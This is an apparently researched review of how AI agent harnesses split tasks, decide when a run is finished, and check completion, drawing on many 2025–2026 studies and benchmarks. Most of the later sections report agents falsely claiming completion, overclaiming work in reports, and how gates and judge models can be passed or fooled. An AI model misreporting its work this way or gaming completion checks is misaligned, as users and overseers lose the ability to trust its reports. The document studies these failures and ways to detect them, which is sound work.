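On 43 travel requests, the open model gpt-oss-120b never chose a correct departing flight without the network. With a handwritten network, it got the departing flight right in 81.4% of requests, both flights in 60.5%, and both flights and the hotel in 39.5%. On the hardest block-stacking puzzles, the success rate rose from below 5% to 70%. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b with a network also beat gpt-oss-120b without one.

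However, the baseline was unusually weak. Without a network, gpt-oss-120b often alternated between reading the request and reading the rules until it ran out of steps. Hsiao and colleagues reduced this problem on the block puzzles by adding one phrase to the goal, which told the agent to have notes on both files. Some of the gain therefore came from making up for a missing instruction, not from the split itself.

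Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote networks for the block puzzles and for a game about moving units around a map. Using these networks worked better than using none, but their results compared with the handwritten networks varied. They were generally less specific than the handwritten ones.

### One step per agent, with a vote

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe MAKER, a system that splits a task as far as possible, giving each model call a single step, and uses voting to correct errors. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

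For each move, a model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position. The harness discards any answer that is too long or has the wrong format, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. It keeps requesting answers until one has come back *k* more times than any other, then passes that answer to the next call.

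If a model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong votes go to a single alternative, the chance that the right answer wins is:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The chance of a perfect run is the chance of getting each step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. If each answer is 99% accurate, requiring a lead of two votes would raise success on the 100-step task above from 36.6% to 99.0%. For the full million-step puzzle, a lead of four would give 98.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises only a little faster than the length of the task.

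This result depends on keeping the steps small. If each call produced many moves, two answers would count as the same vote only when every move matched, and the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error, using the small model gpt-4.1-mini and accepting an answer to each step once it led by three votes. The formula assumes independent errors, but the errors were not fully independent. A few steps were unusually error-prone, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted reduced these shared errors.

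The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each step has one correct move, the steps are nearly alike, and the position of the disks contains everything the next call needs. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the experiment shows that a model can carry out a very long plan but doesn't test whether it can find one. Voting offers little protection against an error that most of the answers share. If every call received the same incomplete list for Mei Davis's order, the answers could all agree and still omit the amounts she asked for.

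### What a split can lose

Requirements left out of the subtask list are the hardest loss to notice, because every subtask on the list can still pass. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the earliest fault in each of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The fault arose in 24 runs while an agent was choosing or dividing the work, and in another 13 at an earlier stage, while the system was setting the goal, limits and permissions. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often a split goes wrong.

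Rolling back often doesn't help with such faults. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

Context can also get lost between subtasks. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026) gives each subtask a separate context and replans only the affected part after a problem. Separate contexts keep irrelevant history out of the model's input, but the model can also miss a fact it needs if the decomposer doesn't pass it on. For example, an agent that receives only "return the water bottle" has no reason to tell Mei Davis what the exchange would have saved.

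Subtasks may not fit together even when each one is complete. For example, one agent can book a flight that lands on Tuesday while another books a hotel room for Monday night. Each booking passes its own check, but the dates don't match. A check on the combined result would find the mismatch, and making the hotel search wait for the flight's arrival date would prevent it.

Splitting a goal further also takes more calls to write the list, pass on context and check each piece. This doesn't always make a run slower. In three of the four tests by Hsiao and colleagues, the network increased the time per step but reduced the number of steps. Chen and colleagues still conclude that heavier decomposition isn't always better, because detailed guidance may not match what the agent needs once it starts work.

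### Whether stronger models still benefit

Most of the large gains above come from older or smaller models. Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compared several forms of plan on difficult web tasks, using GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-2.5-VL. The effect depended on the model and the form of the plan, and the usual list of subgoals was not always the right choice.

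*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared four ways of planning. Splitting the goal into levels worked best on SWE-bench, while searching among alternatives worked best on ALFWorld. The best method sometimes differed between models on the same benchmark, and the models did not reliably choose it for themselves.

*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as the controller of a simulated robot arm. In one version, the model worked directly towards the goal. In the other, an extra call first split the task into subtasks, which the model then carried out in order. The success rate was 65.0% without the split and 61.7% with it, and the average time rose from 13.9 minutes without the split to 16.5 minutes with it.

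The difference in success is two runs out of 60 (20 tasks, three runs each), which could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives no sign that the split helped, but this result may not carry over to long office or software tasks, where an agent has more requirements to forget. The robot's main difficulty was seeing exactly where things were, which no list of subtasks could have fixed. Sharper images raised its success rate from 65.0% to 83.3%.

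## Who decides that a task is finished?

The harness ends an agent's run, usually in response to a signal from the model doing the work, a second model, a test or a counter. Each kind of signal shows something different.

| Termination signal | Source | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply with no tool call | The working model | The model has requested no further action this turn | Whether it has finished, given up or asked a question |
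| A call to a finish tool | The working model | The model claims to be finished | Whether the claim is true |
| A fully ticked checklist | The working model | The model has marked every item as done | Whether each item is done, and whether the list covers the goal |
| A verdict on the work | A second model | The evidence looked sufficient to that model | Anything the model did not see or misjudged |
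| A passing test | Code | The tested property held when the test ran | Untested requirements and later changes |
| A limit on turns, time or spending | A counter | The run has used up its allowance | Whether any of the work is done |

A reply with no tool call is the most ambiguous of these signals. The shop's agent sends a message without calling a tool both when it asks Mei Davis to confirm the return and when it announces that the return has gone through. A finish tool removes this ambiguity because the model has to call it explicitly, though the claim that the task is finished can still be false.

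A checklist gives the harness more detail, but the working model usually ticks the items itself. Claude Code, a coding agent, lets developers test each tick with a hook, a check that the harness runs at a fixed point. According to Anthropic's documentation, one hook runs whenever the agent marks an item complete, and if tests fail, it can keep the item open and send the model the reason. Even a fully tested list shows that the task is finished only if it has plan coverage, meaning that passing every item implies that the goal is met.

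### How 17 frameworks end a run

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* surveys 17 frameworks and records, for each one, what makes the loop continue or stop after a turn and where that signal comes from. The researchers fixed their categories in advance and required a quotation from a primary source for every entry.

| What the harness reads | Examples |
|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the model's text | CAMEL, AutoGen |
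| Whether the reply contains a tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, LangChain |
| A call to a finish tool | Hugging Face's smolagents, Google's Agent Development Kit |
| An event or condition in the program's own state | LlamaIndex, Dify |
| An iteration limit | Microsoft's Semantic Kernel |

OpenAI's toolkit treats a reply as final if it is text of the required type and contains no tool calls. Anthropic's toolkit runs until Claude replies without a tool call, and developers can set a turn limit. In smolagents, the model must submit its answer through a dedicated tool. Google's older loop had an exit tool and an optional iteration limit, and its replacement has a tool for finishing the task.

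Only three of the 17 use program state or a counter to decide when a task is finished. CrewAI is unclassified because its documentation gives an iteration limit but no rule for normal completion. Program state can also depend on the model. For example, LlamaIndex stops when a step in the developer's workflow returns a stop event, and a developer could write a step that does so whenever the model reports success.

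The researchers chose well-known frameworks rather than a random sample, so the survey doesn't show how common each design is overall. They also read the source code of five runtimes used in deployed products, including Home Assistant and the coding agent OpenHands. All five check for tool calls. In OpenHands, a text reply with no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task. The code has a separate status for stuck runs, but an agent that pauses halfway to comment on its progress is still marked "finished".

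A reply without a tool call doesn't always mean that the agent has finished, and treating it that way can stall a run. One study ran eight models on 12 scripted scenarios, six times each. When the harness handed control back after any reply without a tool call, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted.

A second version required the model to add a progress marker to its replies, and this version's task completion rate was 13.0 percentage points lower. Of its runs, 22.7% ended because the marker was missing and 1.6% because the model claimed completion too early. The prompt for this version also had extra instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

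A turn limit stops a failing agent from running indefinitely, but reaching it doesn't show that the task is finished. The default limit is 5 iterations in Semantic Kernel, 20 steps in Vercel's AI SDK and 500 iterations in OpenHands, regardless of how much work the task needs. When an agent built with LiveKit, a toolkit for voice agents, reaches its limit, the harness blocks further tool calls so that the model has to produce a message. That message has the same form as a final answer, so the run can appear to have ended normally.

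### Claude Code's goal command and stop hooks

By default, Claude Code stops when Claude judges that the work is done. A user can hand that decision to another model with the `/goal` command, followed by a condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean". Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a cycle of four steps:

1. Claude works for one turn, with the condition as its instruction.
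2. The harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. If a background command is still running, the harness postpones this check.
3. The small model returns one of three verdicts, "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", with a short reason.
4. After "not yet met", Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. After "met" or "impossible", the harness clears the goal and records it as achieved or failed.

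The "impossible" verdict lets the run end without a claim of success, which a simple choice between "done" and "not done" would not allow.

The evaluator cannot run commands or open files, so it can use only what appears in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose a measurable result, name the command that proves it and list anything that must not change. A condition about tests works because Claude runs the tests and their output appears in the conversation. But if Claude then edits the code without rerunning the tests, the evaluator has to detect that the result is out of date. The checker in *StateAct*, by contrast, can inspect the machine itself.

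The goal command is a temporary stop hook, which runs each time Claude finishes responding. Developers can also write permanent stop hooks of three main types. A script can run tests or inspect files. A prompt hook makes one model call and suits decisions that need only the information the hook receives. An agent hook starts a second agent, which can use tools for up to 50 turns before returning a verdict. Anthropic calls agent hooks experimental and recommends scripts for production work.

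A hook script can block Claude from stopping by exiting with code 2, which also sends Claude the script's error message. Most other error codes let Claude stop. Many test programs exit with code 1 when a test fails, so a hook that passed on that code would let Claude stop with failing tests.

Stop hooks also run when Claude pauses for reasons other than finishing a task, such as to ask a question. A hook that requires passing tests could then make Claude continue without the answer it needs.

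Claude Code overrides a stop hook after eight consecutive blocks with no tool call in between, to prevent an endless exchange. The count returns to zero whenever Claude calls a tool, so an agent that keeps running useless commands never reaches the cap. To limit a goal more tightly, a user can add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns", which the evaluator also judges from the conversation. A run could meet that condition on turn 20 with the tests still failing, so an "achieved" entry for such a goal doesn't prove that the tests passed.

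### StateGate's three checkpoints

*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses code to decide whether an agent may move on. It divides a long job into stages and gives each stage to a fresh agent, with only the instructions and tools for that stage. The agent can record what it claims to have done, but only the harness can change the official record of progress.

In a security audit, the harness applies three checks:

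- At the end of code analysis, it counts the files that the agent has saved, to catch an agent that stops before covering the whole target.
- At the start of a stage, it reads the official record to confirm that the stage may begin.
- Before final verification, it looks for an evidence file for every step of the required diagnosis.

When a check fails, the harness adds the missing items to the prompt and runs the preceding stage again. If the check still fails after a set number of retries, the harness stops the whole run and reports a failure instead of accepting the unfinished work.

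The framework also tampers with sample outputs and checks that the right gate rejects each one, which exposes gates that would accept anything.

Huang and colleagues compared four setups on one audit, in which the agent had to find a hidden flaw in how a Java program checks users' identities. The agent first had to decompile the program, that is, turn the compiled files back into readable code.

| Setup | Files decompiled | Files analysed | Flaw found | Time (minutes) |
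|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 6 | 6 | No | 34.7 |
| Workflow graph | 0 | 0 | No | 55.1 |
| Workflow graph with stage gates | 25,232 | 19 | No | 79.8 |
| StateGate | 178 | 178 | Yes | 66.5 |

The third setup shows why a gate should do more than count output. The agent produced more than 25,000 files but analysed only 19, and the harness relied on the agent's own report of its work within each stage.

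The comparison is weak evidence for StateGate as a whole, since it covers one task and gives a single result per setup. StateGate also changed the prompts and restricted the tools, so the gates may not have caused the difference. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can make an agent open the right file but cannot make it understand the code.

### A completion manager for formal proofs

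In *Math Foundation Formalization Agent*, Xie, Dou and colleagues (2026) combine code checks with a language model's judgement to decide whether a task is finished. Their agent writes mathematics in Rocq, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. In early experiments, the agent reported success while some theorems still had no proof, or after finishing only part of a task with several theorems. It also compiled a test file that it had written along the way and concluded that the original task was complete.

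The harness now tracks the run with a state machine, a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. A run begins in an initial state and moves to "executing" when the agent edits a file. Each attempt to compile leads to "compile success" or "compile failure", and any later edit discards that result so that an agent can't compile a working file, break it and still pass. The run reaches "task success" only after a further check. The code defines a sixth state for failed tasks, but runs never enter it, and the harness records failures in a separate field.

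When the model stops calling tools, the harness does not end the run immediately. Unless the task is an analysis, it first requires a successful compilation, then applies the rules for that type of task:

| Task | What the completion manager requires |
|---|---|
| Prove theorems | The target file compiles, and every requested theorem has a complete proof |
| Create a file | The file is not empty, compiles and has no unfinished proofs, and an LLM judges that it meets the goal |
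| Modify a file | The file has changed, compiles and has no unfinished proofs, and an LLM judges that it meets the goal |
| Compile a file | The file compiles |
| Analyse a problem | The answer gives a cause, a location and a suggested repair |

If a check fails, the model receives the reason and continues. The run ends as a failure after three replies in a row with neither a tool call nor a passed check.

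The scan for proof tasks looks for missing or unfinished proofs of the requested theorems, but it doesn't reject a new axiom elsewhere in the file, so an agent could assume the hard part as an axiom and then prove the theorem from it. The rules for creating and modifying files do reject new axioms.

Xie and colleagues checked the assumptions behind representative theorems outside the completion manager. They did not keep enough records of the agent's runs to report success rates, so it is unclear how many false completions the manager prevents.

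### Agents that never stop

A harness can also make the opposite error and never end the run. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 open-source agent projects for "infinite agentic loops", in which an agent can keep calling models or tools with no effective limit. Their program analyzes the source code without running it. It traces the paths that lead back to another model or tool call and checks whether each path has a limit.

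The program found 340 candidates, and a language model narrowed them to 74. The researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the projects searched. The true share may be higher, because the program covers only eight frameworks and cannot detect every case from the code. A confirmed loop could run without limit, but it may never have done so.

Of the 68 loops, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls and 14 were conversations between agents. Sixty-five could run up large bills for model calls. An outsider may be able to trigger a loop with ordinary input, such as a document that keeps causing an error.

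One example is a customer-service assistant that NVIDIA published as a template. If the model returns an empty reply, the harness adds a message asking for a real answer and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns usable text or a tool call, but nothing limits the number of attempts, and each one lengthens the context. Hou and colleagues don't count such an exit as a bound, because it depends on what the model produces. Models controlled the ending in 26 of the 68 loops.

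A done-gate can also keep a run from ending, because each time it rejects the work, the agent tries again. StateGate allows a fixed number of retries. Claude Code's cap of eight is weaker because the count resets with every tool call, and a turn limit written into a goal depends on a model's reading of the conversation. The number of attempts also needs a limit, since a cap of 20 turns per attempt cannot end a run if the gate can keep starting new attempts.

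## How often are agents wrong about being finished?

Agents often claim to be finished when they are not. The share of failed runs that end in a false completion ranges from 3% in one telecom test to more than 80% in one robot test. This spread comes partly from differences in models and tasks, and partly from how studies calculate the rate, because some divide false completions by failed runs, some by all runs and some by explicit claims of completion. Agents also make the opposite mistake and finish the work without saying so.

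### Customer service and personal apps

The largest count comes from Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Advani took 9,876 recorded runs of *τ²-bench* by eight models and examined the 1,730 that the oracle had marked as failures. Advani classified the agent's last message in each failed run by searching for set phrases. Phrases such as "has been" or "all set" counted as a claim of completion, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. In a sample of 200 runs checked by hand, the search gave the same classification 91.5% of the time.

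| Domain | All runs | Failed runs | False completion (% of failures) | Admitted failure (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | 38 | 17 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | 28 | 24 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 79 | 18 |

Across the three domains, the rate varied from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

In this count, a run can be a false completion even if the agent's statement is true. If an agent correctly tells Mei Davis that her return "has been submitted" but never mentions the $41.64, the run fails and the phrase counts as a claim of completion.

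Advani suggests that the telecom rate is so low because the simulated customer, who can check the phone directly, reduces false completions. But telecom is the only domain in the data with such a customer, and it has just 15 false completions. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* reports telecom runs with no customer, in which the agent ends the run by calling a "done" tool. GPT-4.1 ended 63 of 114 tasks this way with a score of zero, and GPT-5.5 ended 30. In one run, the agent stopped with a measured connection speed of 27.5 Mbps when the task required at least 200. These results fit Advani's suggestion but don't test it, since the models differ and a score of zero doesn't always mean that the agent made a false claim.

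Advani's second set of runs comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents handle email, payments, shopping and other personal tasks. The agent writes "success" or "fail" in a status field when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", and Advani left them out. The other two produced 1,879 failed runs with a status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had written "success". The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are from around 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

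### Why the rates differ

The same 1,425 false completions give very different rates depending on what they are divided by. Advani's counts for the two remaining designs allow four versions:

| Divided by | Number of runs | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with a status | 1,879 | 75.8% | When the agent fails and reports a status, how often does it report success? |
| All failed runs, if runs without a status also failed | 2,921 | 48.8% | When the agent fails, how often does it claim success? |
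| Runs that claimed success | 2,014 | 70.8% | When the agent claims success, how often is it wrong? |
| All runs | 3,510 | 40.6% | How often does a user receive a false claim? |

Someone who has just received a claim of success needs the third rate, the share of such claims that are false. This rate depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. On *τ²-bench*, most runs succeeded, so false completions made up 35.6% of failures but only 6.2% of all runs. If every successful run had also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims would have been false.

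For agents that operate a computer, *CURA* (2026) measured the third rate directly. Of 331 completion claims, 64 (19%) were false. Claims became less accurate as runs grew longer, so they were least reliable on the tasks a user would find hardest to check. In another 23 runs, the agent solved the task but never claimed to have done so.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) found much higher false-claim rates on web tasks that the researchers had made harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text ended 99–100% of these runs with the completion action, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. An agent that always claims completion has a false-claim rate equal to its failure rate, so harder tasks raise the rate even if the agent's behavior stays the same. None of these benchmark figures can therefore be used as the rate in everyday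 use, where the mix of tasks is different.

### Overclaims and underclaims by robot agents

The choice of denominator can change which agent looks worst. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. Nine combinations of model and harness each attempted 25 tasks three times. An agent could end an attempt by calling "done" and stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the physical result. Agents were instructed to make this call both when they had finished and when they could not proceed, so they could always report failure.

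The table shows four of the nine combinations. An overclaim is a false completion. In an underclaim, the agent succeeds but reports failure.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | Gemini 3.6 Flash, reference harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts (of 75) | 55 | 37 | 34 | 15 |
| Overclaims | 3 | 13 | 11 | 19 |
| Underclaims | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
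| No claim | 3 | 12 | 21 | 38 |
| Overclaims as % of all attempts | 4.0 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Overclaims as % of explicit claims | 4.2 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 51.4 |
| Overclaims as % of failed attempts | 15.0 | 34.2 | 26.8 | 31.7 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash has the highest overclaiming rate among explicit claims, but Claude Opus 5 with the reference harness has the highest among failed attempts. Gemini often ran out of time or tool calls before it could claim anything, which lowers its rate among failed attempts. The effect is stronger for Claude Sonnet 5, which overclaimed once in 75 attempts but made no claim in 70 of them.

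Of the four combinations in the table, GPT-6 Astra succeeded most often and had the lowest overclaim rate with all three denominators. It reported 14 of its 20 failures, while Opus 5 reported 14 of 38 with one harness and 12 of 41 with the other. Opus 5 overclaimed about as often with either harness, but more of its attempts ended without a claim in Claude Code. There were only two underclaims in all 675 attempts.

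*RUIBench* (2026), another benchmark for robot control, found false completions far more often, in 82.1% of failed episodes for Claude Code and 70.9% for Codex. The limits on each attempt may explain part of the difference. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, 18 of Claude Code's 41 failures ended at a limit with no claim. It made a claim in the other 23, and 11 of those claims (48%) were false.

An agent that reaches the goal can also fail to stop. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each run two scores to separate reaching the goal from stopping. The first required only that the simulated house be in the right state at the end, while the second also required a correct final report. The agents saw only camera images and were not told whether their actions had worked. Across 1,000 episodes, two models reached the right state almost equally often, Doubao-Seed-1.8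 in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%. When a correct report was also required, Doubao's score fell to 37.1% and InternVL's to 17.4%.

InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of those it used up its remaining steps without reporting that it was finished, mostly by moving around the house. Claude Sonnet 4 falsely reported that it was finished in 69.9% of all episodes. A done-gate could catch some of those false reports, but it wouldn't help when InternVL fails to report, because there is no claim to check.

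Chen and colleagues gave the agents better information about individual actions by telling them when an object was too far away or a path was blocked. This did not eliminate either fault. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but episodes with no report rose by 8.5 points, and its final score rose by only 0.9. The stronger models gained much more, since they already tended to report correctly once they reached the goal.

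### Reports made during the task

A harness might read an agent's view of its progress during a task as well as at the end. In its main test, *The Unreliable Progress Bar* required agents on the *τ²-bench* telecom tasks to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. For each message, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and determined the true stage from the environment's state.

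Four of the eleven models that ran the full set hardly ever added the tag. The table shows how often five of the other seven gave the correct tag.

| Model | Before acting (%) | Mid-task (%) | After completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6 | 74.1 | 63.8 |

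GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged their stage accurately at the start and end of a task but almost always wrongly in between. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named an earlier stage, and the other 10–18% were premature "completed" tags. A wrong tag didn't always harm the work, since one GPT-5.5 run succeeded even though both of its mid-task tags indicated that it had not yet acted.

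GPT-6 Astra made no mid-task errors, but after about half of all completions it reported that the task was still at an earlier stage. It never used "completed" at the 18 points where it had correctly handed the customer to a human, or at the 42 other points where the customer had not yet said that the problem was solved. It may have read "completed" as "the customer's problem is resolved", a reasonable reading but not the one the researchers scored. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also under-reported completion.

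GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both wrapped their tagged replies in extra code, which was removed before calculating the results in the table. With the code left in, the researchers' strict parser rejected every one of GPT-6 Astra's tags. A harness with a similarly strict parser would have received no usable progress reports from GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate model mid-task.

### What a clean self-check is worth

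Most command-line agents test their work before they stop. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* studied ten models, with three runs per model on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Three language models marked the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the run up to that point and applied the official tests to see whether the solution was right before the agent began checking it.

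The agents went on to check their solution in 99.5% of these runs without being instructed to. The checks exposed 61.4% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.4% of those. The checks showed no apparent error in 90.3% of correct solutions. The share of tasks solved rose from 31.9% at the first complete solution to 57.3% at the end of the run.

A check that finds nothing wrong is much weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Its value depends on how many first solutions are right to begin with, which Bayes' rule makes exact. If *p* is the share of first solutions that are right, the chance that a solution with a clean check is right is:

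0.9025*p* / (0.9025*p* + 0.3857(1 − *p*))

The first number is the share of right solutions that pass, and 0.3857 is the share of wrong ones that the checks miss. For 1,000 solutions, the formula gives:

| | 30% of first solutions right | 80% of first solutions right |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions with a clean check | 271 of 300 | 722 of 800 |
| Wrong solutions with a clean check | 270 of 700 | 77 of 200 |
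| Chance that a clean check means a right solution | 50% | 90% |

With the same quality of checking, an agent's claim to be finished is therefore right about half the time on hard tasks and is fairly good evidence of success on easy ones. The measured average across the ten models was 51.5%, close to the figure in the first column.

The calculation is an illustration, because the detection rate changes as models improve. GPT-5.5 got 49.2% of its first solutions right. At that rate the formula predicts 69%, but the measured figure was 64% because GPT-5.5's checks exposed only 49.6% of its errors. Checks by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, exposed 69.8% of its errors, perhaps because a weaker model makes more obvious mistakes.

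The 61.4% may also overstate what the agents noticed. Under the labelling rules, an error counts as exposed whenever a check's output visibly contradicts the task, even if the agent at first overlooks the contradiction. Language models applied these rules. On 20 runs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the models got all the labels right for 77–87% of runs.

### Detecting false completions from the transcript

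If agents can't reliably judge their own work, a developer might ask a second model to read the transcript. Advani tested five models as judges on *τ²-bench* runs, with five prompts. The measure was the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false completion a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed from the transcript. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not improve on this result.

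The judges tended to accept confident language. They judged a run a failure when the agent admitted failing, but were much more likely to judge it a success when the agent announced success. This made them prone to miss false completions, in which the agent fails but announces success.

A simple text classifier did better. It counts words and pairs of words in the transcript and learns from labelled runs which ones go with false completion. It scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If a company reviewed the 10% of runs with the highest scores, it would find 72% of the false completions using the classifier, compared with 13% using the best judge. The classifier takes about a thousandth of a second per run, and a judge takes roughly four seconds.

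The comparison favours the classifier because it trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the judges received none. The classifier learns how failed runs in a particular domain tend to read, and it can't check whether a return exists. Its score fell to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding a hundred labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest version back up to 0.83. Half of the runs in the top 10% were false alarms, so the classifier can choose runs for a person to review but shouldn't reject work by itself.

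On AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 using only the sequence of calls the agent made. However, that test contained only failed runs, so the score measures how well the classifier separates false claims of success from admitted failures, which a harness can already do by reading the status field. The test doesn't measure the harder task of separating false claims from true ones.

In some tasks, the transcript doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent repeatedly edited a website to increase signups. After each edit, a simulator that the agent could not access calculated signups from features such as page size and the number of form steps. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups stayed level or fell in 56% of them. When the harness accepted the agent's claims, later edits undid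 part of the earlier gains, and signups ended 19% below the best level reached.

A stronger model acting as judge did not solve the problem. It read the page, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, but 44% of the edits it accepted had reduced signups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the files showed whether the agent had succeeded, the same judge accepted no false improvements. This suggests that its errors on the first task came from missing information rather than a lack of ability.

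Park and Choi describe their study as a pilot, with one agent and few runs. It used a simulator's formula in place of real visitors, who might have liked some of the edits that the formula scored as harmful. The agent was also claiming progress on an open-ended goal rather than saying that a task was finished.

### Mistaken claims and knowing ones

An agent knowingly makes a false claim of completion only if it has worked out that the task is unfinished and claims success anyway. The rates above come from comparing claims with outcomes, so they don't separate these cases from mistakes.

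An agent can wrongly declare a task finished without having seen any sign of failure. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, the researchers forged a success message from a shopping site. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return that failed, received the forged message and declared the task finished. It should have checked the order's status first.

Other agents complete part of the work and treat all of it as done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to the wrong place and reported "Done". As a result, the change request it was supposed to update was never updated. Claims that overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in that study, and the largest group covered work with unfinished requirements.

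In *RUIBench*, a fresh model looked at the final camera images that the agents had already received, and it recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents therefore had enough evidence to recognise most of these failures, but the result doesn't show that they did.

An agent that misreports its own actions comes closer to knowingly saying something false, because its history contains the facts. In one experiment in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents overclaimed what they had covered in 50.3% of the reviews they left incomplete. But an agent with a long history may lose track of which files it has opened.

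Training could produce either kind of claim. If training rewards reports that look successful, a model can learn to write them whether or not the work is done. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims that its o3 model made about its own actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes it as a plausible cause of overclaiming more generally but does not test it.

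An agent may also claim success simply as a way to stop. Chen and colleagues found that 65–88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. The models may have badly misjudged the situation, or they may have treated the report as the normal way to end an episode, and the data fit both explanations.

The meaning of "finished" can also shift. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* reports a scripted test in which the agent lost a tool it needed for the last step, and that step was assigned to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task as a whole was still unfinished. Some of those agents may have meant that their own part was complete.

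An agent's written reasoning can help show whether a false claim of completion is a mistake or a lie, but it may not reflect everything that led to the claim. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false completion claims in Advani's *τ²-bench* runs, often reasoned that an action should have worked and then reported that it had, without checking. That looks more like a careless inference than a lie. An agent that noted a failing test and then reported that all tests passed would be clearer evidence of lying.

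## How does a done-gate check completion, and what does it guarantee?

A done-gate can guarantee that the work it accepts is correct, but only if its checks cover everything the goal requires. It cannot guarantee that the agent will finish. Goal-Autopilot, a design from June 2026, turns the goal into a plan and runs a command to check each part. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), which accepts an answer only if it can trace every required value to a recorded tool result.

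### How Goal-Autopilot runs a task

Goal-Autopilot is a harness for agents that work with nobody watching, such as overnight. A run goes like this:

1. The goal compiler, which is a call to a language model, turns the user's goal into a definition of done and a series of states. Each state has a description of the work and a check, which is a command that passes or fails.
2. Before the agent acts, an auditor compares this plan with the goal. If the plan seems to leave something out, the run ends there as a stall.
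3. A scheduler advances the run one short step at a time. At each step the harness loads only the saved plan and its current state, not the earlier conversation, so the context doesn't grow with the length of the task.
4. The harness runs the check for the current state, and the run moves on only if the check passes.
5. The harness records "done" only if the checks have run and passed. If time runs out first, the run is a stall.

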